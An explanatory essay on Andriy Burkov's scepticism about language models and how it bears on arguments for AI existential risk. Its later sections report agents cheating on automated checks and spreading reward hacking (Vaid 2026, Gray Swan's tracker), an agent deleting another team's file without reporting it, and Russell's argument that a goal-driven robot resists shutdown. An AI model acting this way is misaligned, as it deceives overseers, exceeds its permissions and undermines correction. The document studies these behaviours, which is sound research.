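# Andriy Burkov on AI hype and warnings of AI catastrophe

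## Who Andriy Burkov is and what he has said

Andriy Burkov is a machine learning engineer and textbook author who lives in Quebec City. He is best known for *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book*, an introduction to the field, and for publicly criticizing claims about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

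Some researchers and company heads warn that the successors of today's models could cause human extinction, or that people could lose the ability to correct or stop them. Burkov has a reputation as a sceptic who dismisses such warnings as hype. He argues that LLMs cannot go beyond their training data, that they have no agency of their own, and that the people who make grand claims about them profit from being believed. He made these arguments mainly against commercial promises, especially that AI agents would soon take over office work, so applying them to the extinction warning requires further argument.

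### Career and audience

Burkov first went online in 1998, at eighteen, in Sevastopol. He began writing small programs that checked websites for new articles and emailed him when one appeared, as he recalled in the Super Data Science Podcast's *LLMs and Agents Are Overhyped, with Dr. Andriy Burkov* (2025), one of his few long interviews. His doctorate, from Université Laval in Quebec, was on decision-making in multi-agent systems, in which several programs act in a shared environment and must take each other into account. He finished it about fifteen years before "agent" became a marketing word, and he draws on it when he criticises the agents now on sale.

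After a job at Fujitsu, Burkov joined WANTED Analytics, a Quebec City firm of about thirty people that collected job advertisements. The consultancy CEB bought the firm, Gartner bought CEB, and around 2023 Gartner sold the business as TalentNeuron, so Burkov worked for four companies "without changing my chair". In March 2025 he led a machine learning team of four there. The company ran 35,000 to 40,000 small programs that downloaded job postings from corporate websites and job boards. His team extracted data from the text, such as the skills an employer wants, the salary, and whether "excel" means the spreadsheet or the verb. His judgements about LLMs come from this kind of work, in which errors reach paying customers. None of these jobs was in safety research or at a laboratory that trains the most advanced models.

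It is unclear whether Burkov still works at TalentNeuron. The Leanpub sales page for his *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book* describes him as a team leader there, while DataCamp, the online school behind the DataFramed podcast, lists this as a former job. Booksellers' author notes tend to become outdated, so DataCamp is perhaps more likely to be right.

The book on that page was published in 2019 and carries praise from Peter Norvig. Norvig co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook, and Burkov refers people to it for the definition of an agent. Burkov then wrote *Machine Learning Engineering*, about applying machine learning to business problems, as a project during the pandemic. *The Hundred-Page Language Models Book* came out at the start of 2025. He also runs his own publishing company, True Positive.

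Burkov's LinkedIn newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence*, had nearly 900,000 subscribers in March 2025. He also has a Substack newsletter, which the directory Reletter lists as *True Positive Weekly*. In mid-2026 it was still appearing every week and had hundreds of paying readers.

### How a language model produces text

Burkov starts his explanation of LLMs with their simplest predecessor, the count-based model. It records how often each word follows each short sequence of words in a large collection of text. In his example, "horse" follows "she rides a" a hundred times and "car" follows it seventy times. If no other words follow it, the estimated probability of "horse" is 100/170, or about 0.59. A program that always picks the most frequent word will write "she rides a horse". Phone keyboards still suggest words in roughly this way.

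The method stops working as the context grows. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, possible four-word sequences, and the number of possible thousand-word sequences has 4,001 digits. Nearly all of these sequences never occur in any collection of text, so their counts are zero.

A neural network avoids this problem by computing the probabilities instead of looking them up. It converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that came next in the text becomes more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, which is 0.69 if the network gave "horse" a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 if it gave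 0.9. Because all contexts share the same parameters, what the network learns from "she rides a" also helps with "he rode the", and it can assign sensible probabilities to sentences that nobody has written. Burkov put a typical training set in early 2025 at 15 to 20 trillion tokens.

The model writes by drawing one token at random according to the probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. In Pondering AI's *LLMs Are Useful Liars with Andriy Burkov*, an interview with Kimberly Nevala of the software company SAS, Burkov used this step to explain why a summary may contain something absent from the original. Suppose "potato" and "tomato" are about equally probable and the model draws "tomato". Every later prediction then depends on text that includes "tomato", so the model goes on writing about tomatoes. Such a false statement, presented as fact, is called a hallucination.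 So-called reasoning models write a long draft before they answer, which gives the final answer more to rely on than one unlucky word.

After this training, a network can continue text but does not hold a conversation. Developers therefore train it further on examples of questions with good answers, and then often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at a task. Burkov described how the Chinese company DeepSeek automated the reward for its R1 model. A program written by the model scored one if it compiled and zero if it crashed, and an answer to a mathematics problem scored one if it matched the known solution and zero otherwise. He called DeepSeek's release probably the most important event for language models since ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning also makes an LLM harder to describe as only a predictor of existing text, since the model learns from the results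 of its own attempts.

### How he uses the models himself

Nevala introduced Burkov as a critic of AI hype rather than of the technology itself, and he uses LLMs in his own work. He recommends them for proofreading, copy-editing and translation, but not for writing. When he tried them on his own book, he found that they constantly made false statements, and that the newer reasoning models tended to defend one false statement with more. While translating the book into French, he grew tired of pasting paragraphs back and forth, so he had an LLM help him build a translation application. It was working after two days, with billing and user accounts.

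At TalentNeuron, his team used LLMs to build the first version of a complex system. A program that finds the careers section of an unfamiliar website, recognises the list of vacancies and extracts titles and locations may need to make fifteen decisions. Training a model for each would have taken four people years. Instead, the team gave an LLM instructions for each decision, found where it failed most often, and trained dedicated models to replace it there. This mattered because errors accumulate. If each of fifteen steps independently goes wrong 15% of the time, the chance that all fifteen come out right is 0.85¹⁵, or about 9%. By early 2025, the system could handle at least half of the websites without a programmer.

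He was even more cautious with the company's chatbot, which answers questions such as what a nurse earns in San Francisco. An LLM interprets the question, but the number comes from a database and the sentence around it comes from a fixed template, so the LLM has no chance to invent a figure.

The notes to another of his podcast interviews rank LLMs as the most incredible technical advance since the personal computer. The publicity for his book on language models also compares their effect on white-collar work to that of the PC. These claims are in slight tension with his complaint to Nevala that predictions about AI replacing particular professions "have no grounds at all", though a technology can change a job a great deal without abolishing it.

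### The argument for existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual argument that AI poses one has two premises:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human abilities across most or all of the tasks that matter for power over the world.
2. Such systems may pursue goals that people did not intend and can no longer correct.

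If both premises hold, people could end up as a weaker party whose interests count for nothing, even if the system bears them no malice. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, though hostile, gives the premise about goals fairly enough when it says the system would destroy people because they are material it can use for something else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.

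The two-premise argument is a simplification, since there are other versions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that their critics in the AI safety community offer "no standard argument to respond to". The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligent systems would confer, including easier access to dangerous technologies, whether or not any system goes "rogue". In his version, the danger would remain even if the second premise were false.

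Burkov's claim about training data bears on the first premise. If LLMs fail on problems unlike those they have seen, making them larger may never produce something that outperforms people in general. His claim about agency bears mainly on the second, because on his account a system that only follows an instruction to act like an agent has no goals of its own that could conflict with ours. It also bears on the first, since he thinks long-range planning is the ability that separates people from other animals and from LLMs. The argument from interests, that we should discount what people say when they gain from being believed, is about how far to trust a speaker. It doesn't bear directly on either premise, because a speaker with shares to sell can still be right about what machines will do.

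*The basic argument for AI safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a 1% chance of superhuman AI arriving within five years would warrant urgent work. A sceptic replied there that LLMs lack abilities such as planning, so their progress is hardly evidence about AGI. Burkov's position in 2025 was close to the sceptic's. The point about planning would have to be nearly certain to defeat the essay's argument, but it only has to be true of the product on offer to defeat a sales pitch for office agents.

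### The record of his statements

Most of what Burkov has said at length comes from a series of podcast interviews in 2025. The conversation with Krohn appeared on 4 March. Leanpub's hour-long *Andriy Burkov, Author of The Hundred-Page Language Models Book & Course* (2025), recorded on 23 June, covers his books, the difficulties of self-driving cars (a field he has also worked in) and his view that excitement about AGI is premature. The series also includes the Pondering AI interview, the DataFramed appearance and the podcast with the comparison of LLMs to the personal computer. The interviews all discuss what LLMs can and cannot do for the people who buy them.

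Burkov hardly mentions extinction. In close to an hour and a half of conversation with Krohn, he made only one remark that touches on catastrophe. Asked how to build dependable multi-agent systems, he said that for people to sleep at night without worrying that their agents will enter the codes and launch nuclear missiles, the agents must be something like AGI, which could be trusted at least as much as a person. He added that even people are so unreliable that secure facilities require two of them to turn two keys. Today's agents, in his view, fall well short of that standard, and building multi-agent systems from them is "a recipe for disaster". He offered the missiles as a vivid example of misplaced trust and did not estimate how likely such an accident is. But the remark is a kind of warning, and it comes from the same low opinion of LLMs that makes him a sceptic. With Nevala he used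 the word "catastrophe" once, about a company that lets an agent order tractor parts unsupervised.

He also did not tell Krohn that AGI is impossible. He compared the claim that AGI may arrive to the claim that teleportation may arrive, and thought nobody had a clear idea how to build it. But he also reasoned that AGI can be built, because evolution somehow produced human minds, and said that once it exists "we'll see if we can trust it". He therefore left the first premise open in the long run and did not answer the second.

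His posts on X, LinkedIn and Bluesky are short and combative, and mostly criticise exaggerated claims about what AI can do. He told Krohn that he filters what he writes on LinkedIn and is more himself on X, a habit left over from Gartner's strict rules about employees' online presence. If he has a blunter opinion about extinction, he is most likely to have posted it on X, though a post leaves little room for an argument. His newsletters are collections of links, and he may not agree with the pieces he links to. Issues of *True Positive Weekly* from the spring of 2026 included pieces on computer chips, on agents that manage other agents, and on how AI could destroy mathematics.

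The notes to the podcast that praised LLMs so highly also include a complaint about unethical people who make unsubstantiated claims, frighten the public and push the gullible into terrible decisions. This could refer to warnings of extinction, but it fits predictions of mass unemployment at least as well, and the notes do not specify which.

Timing partly explains Burkov's silence on extinction. Neither Krohn nor Nevala asked him about it, and in 2025 the subject was still fairly specialised. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, spread widely online. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. Burkov had given his long interviews more than a year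 earlier, and in them he was responding to the people selling AI in 2025.

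## Whether language models can go beyond their training data

Burkov's argument about what LLMs can do starts from a rule that applies to every machine learning model: it works best on cases like those it learned from. In his 2025 interviews, the argument has four steps:

1. An LLM is reliable only on problems that resemble its training data.
2. Users cannot see that data, so they cannot know in advance which problems those are.
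3. The model cannot tell when a question lies outside what it knows, and it answers anyway.
4. It cannot plan over an open-ended future, as people can.

Burkov thinks an LLM would need two abilities it lacks, planning and recognising its own ignorance, to come closer to AGI. This is why he compared AGI with teleportation on the Super Data Science Podcast in March 2025.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

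A model's training distribution is the range of cases its training data covers. On Pondering AI, Burkov gave the example of a program that sorts pictures of animals. If its developers list an animal as a category but supply no pictures of it, the program will always be wrong about that animal. He expects LLMs to have the same limitation. An LLM can pick the place names out of a document because its training text was full of place names. But a chemist who wants it to pick out molecules that nobody else has worked on would have to spell out the procedure line by line, which is ordinary programming in English instead of Python, with a less certain result. Burkov also bet that LLMs would do badly at writing hardware drivers, since developers rarely put such low-level code online.

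Burkov says that rare kinds of text rely on parameters that training hardly adjusted, so the model represents such text poorly and what it computes from those representations is unpredictable.

This makes test results misleading. Suppose a company tests an LLM on requests that its own staff invented, all of familiar kinds, and the model gets 98% right. If 40% of customers' requests are of unfamiliar kinds, and the model gets only 40% of those right, its accuracy in use is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.4, or about 75%. Burkov complains that the developers can't even tell what kind of fix they need. A few extra training examples might be enough, or the requests might lie so far from the training data that no number of examples would help.

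Companies keep their training data secret to protect themselves from competitors and, Burkov believes, to hide the copyrighted books in it. A few models come with their full dataset, but he estimated those datasets at four or five trillion tokens, about a quarter of what a leading model used in early 2025.

Publishing the data would not fully solve the problem, though, because someone would still have to decide what counts as resembling it. Burkov offers no measure of this, and his own work shows why the argument needs one. To train programs that find the salary in a job advertisement, his team at TalentNeuron used to label examples by hand in each of about 25 languages. By 2025 the team could add a new language without labelling anything, because a model trained on the old labels also worked on the new language. Salaries in Japanese and Russian advertisements look very different. The model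 had seen plenty of text in both languages during its general training, but it still applied the skill to text quite unlike the labelled examples it had learned from. Without a measure of resemblance, a defender of the argument can always say after a success that the problem must have been close to the data.

### Recognising ignorance

Most people will send you to a specialist if you ask about a subject they don't know, but Burkov thinks LLMs have no mechanism for doing this. He told Pondering AI that even a certainty score would not help, because neural networks that classify things tend to give scores of 90% to 98% whether they are right or wrong.

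Burkov tested OpenAI's o3-mini by asking whether his new book was good, knowing that the book had come out after the model's training data ended. The model answered that experts and readers praised it, but its visible reasoning stated that it had little information about the book and that Burkov's reputation would justify a favourable answer. He took this as proof that an LLM cannot tell knowledge from speculation. However, since the reasoning acknowledged the lack of information and the answer omitted it, the error looks more like a failure to report ignorance than a failure to detect it, and developers may be able to correct it through training.

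Burkov thought the early attempts to train models to say they did not know something were mere tricks. One Chinese company had trained its model to say that it did not recognise obscure people. The model told him it had never heard of Andriy Burkov, then correctly named him as the author of *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book*.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis now measures how often models guess. It takes the factual questions a model does not answer correctly and calculates the share it answered falsely instead of declining. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), the firm put this rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

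The higher figures support Burkov's claim. Two of the strongest models still invent an answer about half the time when they don't have one, and his advice to verify anything important remains sound. The 4% figure is harder to reconcile with his claim. A model could reach it by declining nearly every question, and Burkov himself teaches that reducing errors usually means giving up some answers. But a model that guesses so rarely without declining nearly everything needs some usable signal of when it doesn't know the answer. The range from 4% to 59% also suggests that guessing is not a fixed property of LLMs and depends a good deal on how developers train them.

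### His predictions and how they turned out

Some of Burkov's claims were specific enough to check:

- In December 2024 he said that the growth in ability from pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, had peaked.
- In early 2025 he wrote to the podcast host Jon Krohn that agents "won't fly", since an agent is only a rebranded LLM.
- In April 2025 he said that no LLM could write a research paper in his field, and that an agent would never fix plasma-control code.

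He also said that Devin, an agent sold as an automated software engineer, solved at most 25% of its tasks. That may well have been accurate for Devin at the time, but it was a poor predictor of how later models would perform. By December 2026 the leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Burkov's prediction about agents, as he first stated it, has failed. On air, he said agents might manage a few narrow jobs, and thought the best candidate was searching the web and summarising the results. In October 2026, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. These results don't show whether agents can be trusted with a company's old internal software, which was Burkov's main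 example of where they would fail.

The claim about pretraining is harder to judge because the laboratories disclose little about how much each stage of training contributes. Burkov may have been partly right, since reinforcement learning became much more important after 2024. But progress can continue after one of its sources peaks, and the results in the next section all came later.

Burkov's field is multi-agent systems, which borrows heavily from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. The best-known AI results are in other fields, though some of those fields are close to his. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) included work on coding theory and on the complexity of arithmetic circuits. Theoretical papers on multi-agent systems also consist of definitions and theorems, so it would be surprising if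 they were the only ones AI could not produce. However, solving a problem somebody else posed does not show that a model can choose a problem worth a paper, so his claim may still be partly right.

Plasma-control code adjusts the magnets that hold very hot gas in place inside a fusion reactor. Burkov presumably chose it because it is specialised and scarce online. Neural networks had already been used to control plasma when he spoke. Degrave and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a network in a simulator and then used it to control the plasma in an experimental reactor. Their work shows that scarce text need not be an obstacle when a machine can practise in a simulator, but it doesn't refute Burkov, because the network was specialised and did not repair code.

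### Open problems in mathematics

Burkov told Pondering AI that when ChatGPT appeared, people had the impression that it could give "answers that no one else could think of". He said they had since learned that LLMs are limited to their training data. Open problems are a good test of this, his central claim, because their solutions are in nobody's training data.

In the first half of 2026, most of AI's successes in mathematics were on questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described mathematicians trying to work out what made these questions special. A sceptic could still say then that AI was doing well on a peculiar kind of problem. That explanation no longer held after September, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and wrote out its results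 in full in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, called it "an incredible accomplishment".

The October release came from the same internal model, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 372 results from about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model. The model completely solved 63% of these and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired fourteen. Each result took about three hours of the kind of computing that ChatGPT's paying customers use. A success rate of about 9% is low for a commercial product, and Burkov could fairly say that nobody knew beforehand which problems the model would solve, but these were problems that professional mathematicians had left unsolved.

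On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with the company's internal Claude models. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, far too long for anyone to read, so mathematicians had to check it in other ways. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did this in a day:

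- They compared the theorem that Alpöge had proved with the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had vetted. The two were identical, so he had not proved something easier by mistake.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Several independent checking programs, written in different programming languages, accepted that exported proof. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

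Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules of the library compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Burkov had said in 2025 that a scientist who gets a proof from an LLM must read through it for mistakes. In this case, software checked the proof, and KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) noted that nobody had yet understood it.

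These were the most famous of many such cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. An AI resolved some of them alone, and people resolved others with heavy help from one.

Burkov's claim that LLMs are limited to their training data is therefore false if it means that they can't produce answers nobody has thought of. A weaker claim is that they only recombine methods people have already published. There is some evidence for this from Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians whose comments appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics.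 He found this trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". So the model was using published material, but in places where the trick's inventor had not thought to use it. If recombining known methods is a limitation, human researchers have it too. Sauer repeated the old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again and again.

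Other mathematicians think the models do more than recombine. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), the computer scientist Amit Sahai wrote that the systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas". Leech and colleagues found that only 78 of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples, which might take less insight to find.

All of this is far from power over the world, which the argument for existential risk requires. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected the ideas in them to become useful once people understood them.

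### Learning from checked answers

Burkov had already described a way to train models on more than existing text when he praised DeepSeek's R1. On the Super Data Science Podcast, he explained how its developers could create exercises that a computer can check. They could take a working program from the internet, delete one part, ask the model to write the missing part, and see whether the program compiled. They could also give the model a logic puzzle with a known culprit and check whether it named the right person. He put the number of exercises at close to a million, none of them marked by a human expert. He later reported training a small 1.5-billion-parameter model this way until it solved about 90% of school-level problems.

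The training works by comparing the model's attempts with one another. Suppose it tries a problem sixteen times and is right twice. If the reward is 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 2/16, or 0.125. The two right attempts are 0.875 above the average and the other fourteen are 0.125 below it. Training then makes the steps in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable, even if nobody has written down the successful solution before.

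Pretraining still matters, because if all sixteen attempts fail, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If *p* is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts will include a success about 63% of the time. If *p* is one in a million, the figure is about 0.1%. A model therefore has to start with problems that pretraining lets it solve occasionally. But practice on those can raise its chances on slightly harder problems, and then on harder ones again, so the training text does not necessarily limit what the model can eventually solve.

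The largest gap in Burkov's argument is probably that he praised R1 yet kept describing LLMs as limited to the documents in their training set. R1's method, which he admired, lets a model go beyond those documents wherever a program can check the answer.

Burkov's argument keeps much of its force for tasks where no program can check the answer. He imagines a company ordering a replacement tractor part from a new supplier who describes it differently. The company finds out whether the AI agent chose correctly only when the part arrives, and it can't place a million such orders for practice. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, but they still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

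For the existential risk argument, much depends on which abilities produce results that can be checked. Programming largely does, and so does breaking into computers, since an attempt either succeeds or fails. Winning a political struggle or running a large organisation produces slow and ambiguous results. Burkov's premises therefore support a forecast of very uneven progress better than they support a forecast that progress will reach a limit.

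### Planning and the teleportation comparison

Burkov also claims that LLMs cannot plan as people do. On the Super Data Science Podcast, he said that crows drop nuts in front of cars to crack them, but use the tool only in the moment. A monkey that needs a stick to reach a banana will sleep with the stick under its belly, because it will want another banana tomorrow. If the bananas stop for more than three or four days, the monkey throws the stick away, whereas a person would keep it in case the bananas came back. People even plan beyond their own deaths, for example by trying to limit global warming for their grandchildren. Burkov called this planning "over an infinite horizon" and said that no neural network has this ability.

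It isn't clear whether Burkov means a difference of degree or of kind. If the monkey falls short because it looks only a few days ahead, then the length of the tasks that AI can finish is a fair measure of progress. That length has grown from minutes to a day or more of skilled work. If the difference is one of kind, no finite task could show that a machine has what people have. A dangerous system wouldn't need an infinite horizon either, because a plan that runs for a few months could do a great deal of harm.

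Many academics shared Burkov's doubts when he made the comparison with teleportation. That same month, Fortune (2025) reported that company heads saw AGI approaching, while many researchers regarded such statements as marketing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AGI could come as early as 2026. The comparison has become less convincing since then, because AI systems have improved measurably on many tasks, including some that Burkov thought beyond them, whereas no partial form of teleportation exists that improves every year.

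Forecasts have moved accordingly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that all the forecasters who wrote it think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers is more likely than not to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They could easily be wrong, particularly if research depends on judgements that no program can check. Burkov's argument is a reason to expect AI to have trouble with such judgements, but not a reason to treat the date as science fiction.

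## Whether systems without goals of their own can be dangerous

Burkov says that LLMs lack agency, meaning goals of their own that they act on. If he is right, it is hard to see how they could pursue goals that people did not intend, which the argument for existential risk requires them to do. Burkov did not draw that conclusion in his 2025 interviews, which were about products. His remark about nuclear missiles suggests that he might not accept it.

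### What counts as an agent

On Pondering AI, Burkov took his definition of an agent from chapter 2 of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In his paraphrase, an agent acts in an environment, knows which actions it can take and what feedback it may receive, and uses that feedback to choose the best next action. It has a purpose because somebody optimised it for that environment. A chess program fits the definition because the legal moves are its actions and winning is its purpose.

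Burkov said that most products sold as agents in 2025 were off-the-shelf LLMs with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's request. These instructions described the LLM as an agent and listed some tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. If you ask such a system what its goal is, it restates the goal in different words, and people mistake this for understanding. Burkov thinks it is only producing text, as it was trained to do. In his view, it does not know that it is solving a problem, so it will not notice if it drifts off its task, for example from bananas to potatoes. He told the Super Data Science Podcast that whatever agency it shows "came from you".

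Under a stricter definition in the notes to another of his interviews, a real agent needs motivation and goals of its own. The textbook's definition doesn't require that. An agent is judged by a performance measure, which the designer normally supplies, and the textbook's standard example is a robot vacuum cleaner. People who fear an AI catastrophe use a similar definition. Western University's *We the Doomers* describes the agent they have in mind as something that observes, plans and acts toward its goal, wherever the goal came from.

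Burkov's description also fits a chatbot with a new prompt better than it fits an LLM that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to complete tasks with tools. That training optimises the LLM for an environment, as his paraphrase of the textbook requires.

### Systems of many agents

Burkov has two objections to building systems of many agents from LLMs: nobody can debug them, and the agents pass on one another's errors.

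A programmer can look for a fault in an ordinary program by stopping it at a chosen line, called a breakpoint, and then running it one command at a time while watching the values change. Burkov asks his listeners to imagine doing this to one agent while 25 others keep working. The agents are independent programs, so nobody can pause them all at the same moment. This is hard even when people have written every agent by hand. It is harder with an LLM, whose reasoning comes from a network of numbers, with no lines of code to step through.

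Burkov said a dependable system would need complete control over every agent, with a fixed schedule and a fixed protocol for messages, so that engineers could inspect the messages and spot anything abnormal. He thinks this is impossible with LLMs, which is probably too strong. LLM agents usually write to one another in ordinary language, and developers can record every message. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, a paper summarised by Meiklejohn (2026) in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, sorted the failures in more than 1,600 recorded runs into 14 kinds. The most common were repeating a step, acting differently from the stated reasoning, and not recognising when to stop. So engineers can often find where a system went wrong, even if they can't say why the network produced the faulty step. The failure rates, 41% to 87% across seven systems, support Burkov's low opinion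 of the agents of that time.

The objection about errors uses the same arithmetic as the fifteen decisions at TalentNeuron. Burkov gave a 15% error rate per step for that chain of decisions, not for agents. At that rate, three independent steps all succeed 61% of the time (0.85³), and ten all succeed 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰). With better agents, the success rate still falls with each added step, but more slowly. O'Reilly's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic Failure* applies the same rule to agents that are right 98% of the time and finds that three in a row all succeed 94.1% of the time.

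The formula assumes that nobody checks the work along the way. Suppose a checker catches nine errors in ten, never rejects correct work, and has each step redone until it passes. Each attempt is right 85% of the time, wrong but accepted 1.5% of the time, and otherwise rejected. The accepted work is therefore right 0.85/(0.85 + 0.015), or about 98.3%, of the time, and ten steps succeed 84% of the time instead of 20%, even though the agent itself is no better.

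The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. If each of its 175,187 modules had independently had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance that none did would have been about one in 40 million. But Lean rejects faulty steps, so the author, human or AI, has to try again.

Checking helps much less when the checker is another LLM that misses the same errors. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that agents built on similar models tend to share weaknesses and may reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them independently. If the checker in the example missed two out of three errors, all ten steps would succeed only 33% of the time.

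Agents can also copy one another's misconduct. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating to pass an automated check without doing the task properly. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated when they saw an empty record of their teammates' work, while 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

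These results support Burkov's objection and show that the problem is one of safety as well as commerce. A random slip may be harmless or easy to notice, but a cheat spreads only if it gets past the check.

### The missiles and the two keys

Burkov does accept that agents can be dangerous, as he showed in his March 2025 remark about nuclear missiles and "a recipe for disaster". He suggested that even a future AGI might need double or triple safeguards, like the rule that two people must turn two keys.

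The rule works because two people seldom make the same mistake at the same time. If each wrongly turns a key one time in a thousand, and their mistakes are independent, both will do so one time in a million. Two copies of one LLM that receive the same misleading message may well make the same mistake, and then the second key adds almost no protection. Merely seeing a teammate cheat made Vaid's agents more likely to cheat. For the second key to add real protection, a person or a very different system would need to hold it.

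The missile example also makes the agency argument less reassuring. In it, somebody connects missiles to an unreliable agent that has no wish to hurt anybody. Burkov therefore grants that a system without goals of its own could kill a great many people. He leaves out the case that most worries those who warn of extinction, in which a system does harm because it is good at its task.

### Effective pursuit of the wrong goal

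Russell, whose textbook Burkov recommends, is among the best-known people to warn of this danger. Chapter 2 of the textbook, the source of Burkov's definition, gives a small example of it. If the designers of the robot vacuum cleaner measure its performance by the amount of dirt it picks up, the robot can score very well by picking up dirt, dumping it back on the floor and picking it up again. The robot is doing exactly what the designers asked, in pursuit of a goal it did not choose.

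In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that whether a machine is conscious doesn't matter for predicting what it will do. If you could tell from a program's code that running it would destroy humanity, learning that the program was conscious would not change your forecast. He adds that a machine doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

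Russell's proposed remedy is to make machines uncertain about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2, on average. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and the robot lets the owner stop a bad one, the average rises to 0.6 × 10, or 6, so the robot does better by leaving the off switch alone. A robot that is certain the plan is worth 10 gains nothing from the owner's veto, and if the owner might use the veto by mistake, the switch becomes an obstacle. The same person could have set the goal in both cases, so the danger here comes from the robot's certainty, not from its choosing its own goal.

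In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use "wanting" to mean a pattern of behaviour. A chess program acts as though it wants to win, and it beats its opponent whether or not the program feels anything. They argue that rewarding a network for success at many hard tasks favours systems that persist and find ways around obstacles, and that developers cannot choose exactly what the resulting system will pursue. If they are right, the kind of training Burkov praised in DeepSeek's R1 could produce goals that nobody assigned.

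Burkov could reply that all of this assumes a competent agent, and that an agent that drifts from bananas to potatoes will not resist being switched off for long. But this is a claim about how well an agent keeps to a task, which can change from one model to the next. Whether the claim is true does not depend on who chose the task.

### How agents behaved in 2026

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The reward-hacking test in the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models, and the company lists it under loss of control. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model went through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary.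 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. One agent, asked to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

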